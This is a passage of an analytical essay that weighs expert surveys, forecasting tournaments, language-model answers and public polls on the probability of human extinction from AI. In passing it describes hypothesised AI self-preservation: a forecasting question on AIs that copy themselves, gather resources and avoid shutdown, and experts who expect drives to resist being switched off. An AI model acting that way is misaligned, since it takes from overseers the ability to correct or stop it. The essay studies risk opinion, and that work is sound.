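| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 respondents expected HLMI in about 18 years and full automation in about 74. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may lead them to give later dates. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers will *adopt* the machines, although the instructions were to consider only feasibility.

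*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites this gap as evidence of framing effects in expert surveys. But it describes HLMI as machines that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much weaker requirement than ESPAI's. The gap is odd because ESPAI's HLMI already covers every task. Under the review's definition, a long gap would be unsurprising, since automating most professions is easier than automating all of them.

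A cleaner test keeps the definition fixed and changes only the form of the answer. Half of the respondents give the probability that HLMI will exist in, say, 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half give the number of years until it is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In 2023, the first group's answers implied an even chance of HLMI within 34 years, and the second group's implied an even chance within 17. The published date of 2047 combines the two. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect in a 2019 survey, where asking for years produced timelines 57% shorter.

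These effects are larger than the difference between the versions of the extinction question, so the inconsistent answers about extinction do not show that researchers are unusually confused about that subject. They do show that a figure such as 5% is a rough indication. The answers are not precise enough to treat the difference between 5% and 10% as a finding about AI.

### What a combined question conceals

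All three versions of the direct question combine extinction and disempowerment. AI Impacts did this deliberately, to cover every outcome that would effectively be the end of humanity, not just those in which literally everyone dies. As a result, nobody can tell from an answer how much of the probability is for extinction alone. One researcher who answers 5% may mean a 5% chance that everyone dies. Another may mean a 0.1% chance of extinction and a 4.9% chance that machines permanently run the world while people live on. The near-certainty claim is about extinction, and these two researchers' estimates of extinction differ by a factor of fifty.

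Some evidence suggests that literal extinction makes up the smaller part. AI Impacts notes that some respondents raised other risks in written comments, and that in its experience AI researchers often express more concern about outcomes other than extinction. This is weak evidence, since few people write comments and those who do may be unusual. AI Impacts also warns that the two outcomes may bring different causes to mind. "Extinction" may make a reader think of an engineered virus, while "disempowerment" may suggest governments and companies gradually handing their decisions to machines.

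The separate question about the long-run outcomes of HLMI provides a partial check. In 2023, 2,704 people answered it, and the median probability for "extremely bad" was 5%, the same as for the general question. Grace and colleagues take the similar medians as a hint that most people who chose "extremely bad" had extinction or similar disempowerment in mind rather than a milder disaster.

The means are much further apart, at 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for the general question. This is another inconsistency, because the "extremely bad" figure should be higher for two reasons. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction, and the item assumes that HLMI exists, whereas someone answering the general question can allow for it never existing. The commenter on LessWrong suggested that some people may think severe disempowerment is *good* and so leave it out of "extremely bad". A few researchers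 may welcome machine successors, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

Support theory offers a more ordinary explanation. In the direct question, the alternative to disaster is a vague "anything else", while the HLMI item names four alternatives, each of which brings its own evidence to mind. Since the answers must add up to 100%, any probability that respondents give to "on balance good" or "neutral" leaves less for "extremely bad".

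The choice of question also affects whether concern appears to be falling or roughly stable. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The mean on the general question rose slightly over the same period.

Because the item is conditional on HLMI, it is also the better test of the near-certainty claim, and the 2023 figures put a low ceiling on the share *q* who answered 90% or more. About 10% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 25%, another 28% gave it between 10% and 25%, and another 20% gave it between 5% and 10%. If everyone below 90% gave the lowest answer in their band, the mean would be

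90*q* + 25 × (0.10 − *q*) + 10 × 0.28 + 5 × 0.20 = 65*q* + 6.3

The actual mean was 9.0, so *q* can be at most 2.7 ÷ 65, or about 4%. Based on the 2024 answers to the direct question, it could be up to 14%. Part of the difference comes from wording, since the HLMI question draws lower answers and HLMI requires less capability than superintelligence.

The definition of HLMI may also affect the answers. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same five outcomes, but most of their respondents read a weaker definition, under which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in the 2016 ESPAI. Less capable machines would presumably be less dangerous. But the surveys were three years apart and mostly reached different people, which could also explain the difference.

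### Percentages and "1-in-X" odds

The largest wording effect on record comes from an experiment with college graduates that Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023 alongside the results of a forecasting tournament. Some participants gave the probability of extinction from AI as a percentage. Others first saw examples of rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1-in-X". Grace and colleagues report that the second group's estimates were lower by nearly six orders of magnitude. A full six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

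The two groups saw different examples and used different answer formats, and either difference could have affected their answers. People tend to give percentages in whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. To say 1 in 20 million, they would have to write 0.000005%, which few people would do. The "1-in-X" format makes it easy to add zeros, perhaps too easy. Someone who merely feels that extinction is very unlikely may write "1 in a million" without having any view on whether 1 in 10,000 would be wrong. The lightning example can also make small answers seem normal. The experiment shows that many people have no stable number in mind, but it doesn't establish that the lower number is correct.

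If AI researchers react in the same way, their median estimate of 5% could be an artefact of the answer format. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to give a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant a tiny chance. AI Impacts concedes that many of the answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them would not change the median and would barely change the mean. For instance, if a fifth of the sample had answered 1% and meant practically zero, correcting those answers would lower the mean by 0.2 percentage points.

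This is a good reply to the idea that researchers rounded up, but a weaker one to the possibility that some use "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". They might well have written "1 in 1,000" if asked for odds.

AI Impacts also argues that if examples of rare events lowered estimates, people who had thought about AI risk for longer would give lower answers, because they would have come across such examples by now. They give similar or somewhat higher ones. But they may have thought about the subject for longer because they were already worried, so the comparison can't show how reflection changes a person's estimate. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one study that has observed the effect. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that something similar might apply to their respondents "at some scale", though quantitative training might limit it. Giving a random half of the next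 ESPAI sample the "1-in-X" format would show whether it changes their answers.

The alternative format produced lower answers, so the experiment is a reason to doubt that the typical researcher's figure is as high as 5%. It gives no support to a figure of 90%.

### Asking without mentioning extinction

Every question so far mentions extinction. Scientific American criticized the framing of the ESPAI question, and naming a disaster may lead people to take it more seriously. An open question avoids this by letting people name their own concerns. O'Donovan and colleagues asked one in their survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern. This seems at first to conflict with ESPAI's finding that about half of researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable.

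ESPAI asks how likely an outcome is, while respondents to the other survey's open question name the problem they rank first. A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI eventually ends in catastrophe and be almost sure that deepfakes are already damaging elections. She may well answer the open question with "misinformation", because it is happening now and she knows what could be done about it. She would be in the 3% only if she ranked extinction above everything else, and she could give it a 10% chance without doing so.

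ESPAI's respondents show the same pattern, since far more of them are seriously concerned about false information than about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents may rate a scenario as highly concerning because they think it is especially likely, especially disastrous or both, so these ratings can't be converted into probabilities.

The samples may also differ. O'Donovan and colleagues had the lower response rate. According to AI Impacts, they also don't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and they apparently excluded about 20% of completed questionnaires from the analysis. AI Impacts is defending its own survey, but these are reasonable grounds for not treating 3% as exact.

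An open question is a poor way to count researchers who see a 10% risk of extinction, but a better way to find those who are nearly certain of it. Someone who believed that AI would almost surely kill everyone within a few decades would be unlikely to list misinformation as the main problem. The exceptions would be researchers who think superintelligence would be fatal but don't expect anyone to build it, so they may worry more about something else. The 3% must also include people who merely think the risk is serious enough to come first, so the share who are nearly certain is probably below 3%.

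## How the answer depends on who is asked

In the latest ESPAI, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10%. Other groups' medians for outcomes of similar gravity range from 0.12% to 25%. The table compares them, starting with the gravest outcomes. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts.

| Group | Sample | Date | Outcome | Horizon | Answer |
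|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, persuasion tournament | 88 | June–October 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, persuasion tournament | 29 | June–October 2022 | Same | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Sceptics, paired study | 11 | April–May 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI | By 2100 | Median 0.12% |
| Worried experts, paired study | 11 | April–May 2023 | Same | By 2100 | Median 20% |
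| Machine-learning researchers, ESPAI | 1,580 in the whole round | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | Median 10% |
| AI safety leaders | 59 | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Nordic researchers and experts | 50 | November 2026 | Extinction or comparable loss of control from AI | Before 2050 | Highest answers 60–80% |
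| Superforecasters, persuasion tournament | 88 | June–October 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2.13% |
| AI experts, persuasion tournament | 30 | June–October 2022 | Same | By 2100 | Median 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | – | May–June 2026 | Same | By 2100 | Median 2.4% |
| Experts, 2026 panel | Panel of 339 in 2025 | May–June 2026 | Same | By 2100 | Median 5% |
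| Researchers, Cybernews survey | 103 | October 2026 | A catastrophe caused by AI | This century | Over 40% gave at least 10% |
| Risk experts, MIT and Queensland | 272 | Reported June 2026 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | None stated | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

Two rows are directly comparable only when they share an outcome and a time horizon. The last row uses an especially low threshold for catastrophe. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the experts judged 18 of these risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe on current trends, and five of them that likely even with reasonable, cost-effective precautions. A financial loss of $101 billion with no deaths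 would count as a catastrophe, as would the death of a million people, about one in 8,000 of those alive. The researchers also warn against adding the risks together, because the categories overlap.

Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarizes the Nordic survey, which the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet carried out. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg gave the highest answers, between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and some declined to give a number because they thought too little is known. A median would leave out that last group. Even the professors' answers were below 90%, though they were estimating the risk before 2050, not the risk if someone builds superintelligence.

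### Months of argument between experts and forecasters

From June to October 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects, to see whether they could persuade each other.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and after that mixed teams, in which they could question each other's reasoning. In the last stage, they also read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout.

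It is difficult to reward accuracy on questions about the year 2100, and nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The organizers therefore paid for accuracy on questions that would be settled within a few years. On the distant questions, they rewarded participants for correctly predicting what others would say. They also rewarded good explanations. Participants thus had a financial reason to understand the other side's view, though they could do so without accepting it.

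*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports a median probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. For 2050, the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%, a nearly fortyfold difference. Months of debate did little to narrow their disagreement.

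Superforecasters and experts were both far from near-certain that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Seven participants gave it a probability of exactly zero, and 95% of the rest gave it 37% or less.

The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their low figure seriously, but that record comes from questions that resolved within months or a few years. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve on mathematics tests, the superforecasters by more. The experts' figure has weaknesses too, because experts were hard to recruit and those willing to spend months on such a project may be unusually open to strange ideas. The background reading on AI risk also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. This may have influenced the forecasts, since the "1-in-X" experiment suggests that many people have no stable number in mind.

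FRI then ran a smaller, more intensive study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 it paired 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, with 11 worried experts and asked them to find out why they disagreed. Neither group moved much towards the other.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, should change people's minds. One was whether evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the participants expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly twenty.

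The two groups gave much closer estimates for the next thousand years. The median probability of severe harm from AI, meaning major population declines, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction, was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the worried experts. This question covered both a longer period and a broader range of outcomes, so the results can't show how much each contributed to the agreement. Many of the sceptics saw a substantial risk from AI, but they must have doubted that a disaster would come this century, or that it would go as far as extinction or permanent collapse.

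### Forecasts for fast and slow progress

FRI now also runs a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make monthly forecasts about AI (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, FRI asked the panel about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive, or over 800 million, die within five years. It put the same question to superforecasters.

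A Bloomberg article carried by Insider.gr gives the medians when forecasters made no assumption about the speed of progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) adds the experts' medians for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

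| Median probability of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, no scenario | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The last row is the most relevant to the near-certainty claim because it assumes that very capable AI arrives. Everyone dying within five years would count as a catastrophe in this sense, so an expert who gives catastrophe a 10% chance can give sudden extinction no more than 10%, while the near-certainty claim requires 90%. The rapid scenario stops short of superintelligence, which a forecaster could think would be far more dangerous. But the scenario has AI matching the best humans by 2030, which would leave seventy years for superintelligence to follow before 2100.

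If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% if progress is slow. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first.

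The superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts' median was 62%, and the public's was 35%. But the superforecasters doubt that such an event would reach a global scale.

Superforecasters gave similar estimates for the same outcome by 2100 in both years, with a median of 2.13% in the 2022 tournament and 2.4% in 2026. The experts' median was 12% in 2022 and 5% in 2026, but FRI asked different people, so the difference doesn't show that experts became less worried. Many of the experts in the tournament had ties to the community that studies existential risk, while the 2026 panel draws on a broader range of experts.

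### A group selected for concern

The highest median in the table comes from people who work on preventing such disasters. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit, holds the Summit on Existential Security for leaders in this field. Before the 2026 summit, the organizers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

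This question doesn't mention AI. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the later effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. At least some of these people would therefore put extinction from AI alone below 25%.

Selection could produce a median this high even if AI safety work never changed anyone's mind. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members, of whom 900 put the risk at 5% and 100 put it at 50%. If one in a hundred of the first group and one in ten of the second take up safety work, the safety field will have 9 people who say 5% and 10 who say 50%. Its median will be 50%, while the profession's is 5%.

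The summit's respondents were an even more selected group. The organizers invited people from a field that already treats these risks as a priority, and some attendees had read the summit's memos before they answered. One critic thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of current thinking about existential risk and AI safety. But the guest list may have left out some of the most pessimistic people. Another critic pointed out that "AI safety leaders" also include groups outside the summit's core community, such as the people around MIRI.

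The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and only nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more. Even in this group, whose members were selected for their concern, at most 15% could have been nearly certain of extinction or disempowerment. The median respondent expected AI able to automate over 90% of jobs by 2033, so doubt that powerful AI will exist can't explain most of the lower figures.

### Researchers in the autumn of 2026

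*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 7, 2026) reported on a survey more recent than ESPAI, in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The source appears to be an online poll by the technology publication Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers between October 1 and 9.

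Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 39.2% of respondents to a Cybernews survey wanted slower development and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, a total of 54.9%. Another 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace. In ESPAI's 2024 round, 34% said a slower global pace would make them most optimistic. Support for slowing down may have grown, but the results aren't directly comparable because Cybernews asked what *should* happen to the most advanced systems, not what pace would make respondents most optimistic.

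Estimates of the risk don't seem to have risen. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing a catastrophe this century. In the 2024 ESPAI, 51% gave at least that chance to extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline. The survey Alliancy reports had 103 respondents, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points, and "catastrophe" could mean something much milder than extinction or disempowerment. The comparison could therefore easily miss a moderate change in either direction.

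Alliancy reports that 9.7% of respondents, or ten people, expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be extremely negative, while 48.5% expected a good one. Human misuse was the greatest danger of the next ten years for 37.9%, and 20.4% chose AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. In addition, 69.6% thought superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough. These respondents could accept the near-certainty claim and still not worry much, because they think present methods can't produce superintelligence.

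### Does knowledge raise concern?

Experts may reach such different conclusions from the same arguments because of what they already believe about AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about advanced AI and said how well they knew various technical terms, but were not asked for probabilities.

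Field describes two sets of opinions. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Field calls this seeing AI "as a controllable tool". People with the opposite view, of AI "as an uncontrollable agent", tended to expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to be more concerned about catastrophe. The two groups therefore first disagree about Yudkowsky and Soares's second premise, that a superintelligence will persistently pursue a goal and resist being switched off.

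These are correlations between answers, and many people must hold some mixture of the two views. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Those answers are consistent, because people can exaggerate a risk that deserves attention.

Field also found that many experts didn't know the main concepts of AI safety, such as instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, like staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of it.) The better people knew the concept, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated.

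Respondents' beliefs about turning AI off followed the same pattern. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. But worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, so their concern could also be why they know more about it.

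The correlation is weak evidence for either explanation. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that risks are overstated is −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Much of this small correlation may come from a few safety researchers, whose work makes them both knowledgeable and worried. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 out of 5 for agreement that the risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27. There were probably only seven safety researchers in that comparison, since each of their reported averages is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme under which Field ran the survey.

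An experiment in the same survey avoids the problem that people choose what they read. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short passages. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED news article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. This is evidence against a large effect of knowledge, but a small or slow effect remains possible, because the passages took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people continued past that point, about 22 per passage.

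FRI's studies gave people far more exposure to the arguments. Superforecasters spent months in discussion with experts in 2022, and the sceptics in the 2023 study spent weeks on AI risk alone, yet neither group changed its estimates much. The 2023 ESPAI survey also suggests that exposure makes little difference, since respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate, 5%, as the whole sample. Reading more therefore seems unlikely to make most sceptical experts share the alarm. The second explanation, that concern comes first, fits these results better, but nobody has tested it directly. A good test would offer a long course to randomly chosen applicants and compare their views a year later with those of the applicants who were not chosen.

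Neither explanation would settle who is right, because people who know a field's vocabulary presumably trust its claims more whether the field is sound, like immunology, or unsound, like astrology.

### Asking the machines

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers ESPAI's general question, word for word. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Answers varied much more among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. Only about one researcher in twenty answered above 70%, so at most about one in twenty can have answered 90% or more. This limits the share of researchers who are nearly certain more directly than the calculations from averages do.

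The models' agreement is not a sign of accuracy. Developers train them on overlapping text that probably includes expert polls and many articles about those polls, and then train them further to give acceptable answers. In 18% of cases, the explanation accompanying the number referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

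More expensive models gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Expensive models tend to be more capable, and Kauk raises the possibility that their answers reflect some information about what AI can do. Their answers may equally reflect more of the published debate. Putting the question to a model trained on text without any published estimates would help to decide between these explanations.

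A standard formula shows how little the number of models matters. If the errors of any two respondents have correlation ρ, the average of *n* respondents is as informative as the average of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two independent respondents. If they all took their figure from the same polls, they add nothing to what those polls already show.

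## What the general public believes

Opinion polls seem at first to contradict the idea that most people reject the claim. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 20% said it was "very likely" that "AI will destroy humanity" and 34% said it was "somewhat likely", a total of 53% after rounding (YouGov, 2025).

However, a majority can call an outcome likely without thinking it almost certain. About a fifth of YouGov's respondents answered "very likely", and anyone who thought AI would almost certainly cause human extinction would presumably have been among them. The share who thought so is probably smaller than a fifth, because some who answered "very likely" would probably have said 70% if YouGov had asked for a number.

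### What the 53% means

"Somewhat likely" could mean 30% to one person and 70% to another. The question also had no deadline, since YouGov asked whether the prediction would come true "at some point in the future". Suppose someone thinks AI has a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity in any given year. The risk is about 1% over ten years (1 − 0.999¹⁰) and about 63% over a thousand years (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). That person could answer "somewhat likely" and still think the coming decade is much safer than Hubinger does.

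YouGov's question about destruction had no "not sure" option, so respondents who were unsure had to choose another answer. On the previous question, about whether AI would have a mostly positive or mostly negative effect on humanity, 13% had said they weren't sure.

The answers to these two questions are also inconsistent. Only 47% expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative, so at least 6% thought AI would probably destroy humanity but didn't expect its effect to be mostly negative. Those respondents can't have thought hard about both questions.

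Some people agree with almost anything a pollster suggests. YouGov listed five predictions about AI, and a majority called each one likely. 61% thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% that it will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents called both predictions likely. By the same arithmetic, at least 14% expected AI to destroy humanity without ever surpassing human intelligence. They may have been thinking of terrorists or armies using AI, but they were not agreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument begins with AI far surpassing human intelligence.

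Agreeing also costs nothing. Nobody who says "very likely" has to change their plans, or defend the answer later.

### Polls since the warnings of September 2026

Several pollsters asked about extinction in the weeks after Coxon's resignation. The most useful poll is the one the London research firm Public First ran for POLITICO from September 13 to 15, because one of its answers resembles the near-certainty claim. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of 2,064 American adults said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, with no difference between the political right and left. Another 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reports that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none. The remaining 15% or so presumably had no opinion.

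The 17% figure is close to the 20% upper limit from YouGov's poll. The 17% may overstate belief in near-certainty, since some people who choose "almost certainly" would give a probability well below 90%. It may also be too low, because the question wasn't conditional on anyone building superintelligence. Still, near-certainty seems to be more common among the public than among AI researchers, of whom at most about one in twenty gave 90% or more in the 2023 ESPAI.

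Other polls used different wording and got very different results. In a survey of registered voters by the magazine The Argument, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% are concerned about human survival. In an October poll that Ipsos ran for ABC News and The Washington Post, 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

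| Poll of Americans | Date | What it asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025 | AI will destroy humanity "at some point in the future" | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Public First for POLITICO | September 2026 | AI destroys humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk, including 17% almost certain |
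| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post | October 2026 | Human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

Quinnipiac's figure is the highest, and its question is the easiest to agree with. A person can be concerned about a 2% chance of dying, and the wording "could potentially" requires an even lower probability. The stronger-sounding answer, "high risk", doesn't require a high probability either. Nanda calls a 10% chance of extinction "ridiculously high" and would presumably have chosen that answer.

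YouGov got a lower figure than Quinnipiac when it asked about technology in general without mentioning AI. In its survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 45% were not. Because AI is a technology, the broader question should have drawn at least as much concern as Quinnipiac's. Researchers' answers about loss of control showed the same inconsistency. The two polls also differ in other ways, so the wording may explain only part of the gap.

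YouGov's 2025 poll (53%) and POLITICO's 2026 poll (63%) asked different questions, so the higher figure does not show that belief in extinction rose. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) nevertheless says that after the September warnings "the belief rose on cue". Also, people who answer "moderate risk" can still think that AI will probably not destroy humanity.

Questions that pollsters have repeated are a better guide, and the answers have changed little. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, a change that could easily be due to chance. Yet 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according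 to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Neither question about AI's effects mentions extinction, so opinion on that could have shifted more.

There is less evidence from other countries. POLITICO's poll of 12,407 adults in six countries probably found that 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France and 45.1% in Germany support pausing AI development. 72news.ru, which reports these figures, describes them as the shares who worry about uncontrolled AI, but its figure for the United States, 47.7%, matches the 48% of Americans who wanted a pause in the same poll. The figures suggest that people in these countries feel much as Americans do about slowing down, but they don't measure how many expect extinction.

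### Ranking AI against other threats

In a 2023 survey, an estimated 4% of American adults picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% who picked nuclear war and 8% who picked a pandemic. Anyone almost certain that AI will cause human extinction would have picked AI, so no more than about 4% could have held that view at the time. People who picked another cause could still have thought extinction from AI was likely.

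The difference between 4% in 2023 and 17% in 2026 could reflect a real change in opinion, since AI became far more capable over that period and its critics became far better known. It could also come from the format of the questions. A question that mentions only AI makes it easy to choose the most alarming answer, whereas a list reminds people of other ways humanity might end. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people choose up to three causes of extinction from a list in August 2025, and 55% included nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

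People also worry more about other dangers from AI than about extinction. In the October 2026 Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. 33% saw a high risk of extinction, the lowest share among the risks reported.

Asking the public for a probability instead might not give a better answer, because the examples and the answer format changed estimates so much in Karger's experiment.

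### Three meanings of "resistance"

People who resist the claim that AI will almost certainly cause human extinction may deny that there is any risk, accept that there is a risk but think extinction is far from certain, or agree that AI will probably destroy humanity but take no action to prevent it.

Few people deny the risk outright. In the POLITICO poll, 7% saw no risk and another 15% saw a "very small" one, so 22% more or less dismissed the danger. In 2025, 14% told YouGov it was "not likely at all", and 11% told Quinnipiac that they were not concerned at all.

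By far the most common view is that AI could cause human extinction but is not almost certain to. In the POLITICO poll, 61% chose an answer between "very small" and "significant", or 46% excluding those who chose "very small". Most researchers hold a similar view.

Most voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't treat it as a priority. In The Argument's survey of 3,008 voters, only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. About 2% thought extinction from AI likely and listed AI, while 25% thought extinction likely but did not list it. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely therefore ranked at least two other issues above AI.

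The title of Jain's article overstates the case in saying that these voters "don't care". A voter might care about AI and still put prices and healthcare first, particularly if she thinks extinction is centuries away or that no government could prevent it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the *Terminator* films in an interview for the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." But a voter who was nearly certain that AI would kill her children within twenty years, and who thought voting could help, would very likely put it among her top two issues.

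Many people do want governments to act. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that about eight in ten Americans say it is extremely or very important that their government keeps AI under human control. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. These are only survey answers, though, and even in surveys the support has limits. In the POLITICO poll, 63% saw a moderate or greater risk that AI destroys humanity but only 48% favoured a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk and did not favour one.

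There is less evidence about what people do. SmarterArticles cites a protest in London in February 2026 that drew about 300 people, which its organizers called the largest ever held specifically about AI safety. That is a very small number for a danger that many people call likely, but most people never protest, even about things they firmly believe. SmarterArticles also notes that AI was missing from a March 2026 Gallup survey of Americans' worries. Gallup chose the 16 topics, so AI's absence is weak evidence of what respondents would have named.

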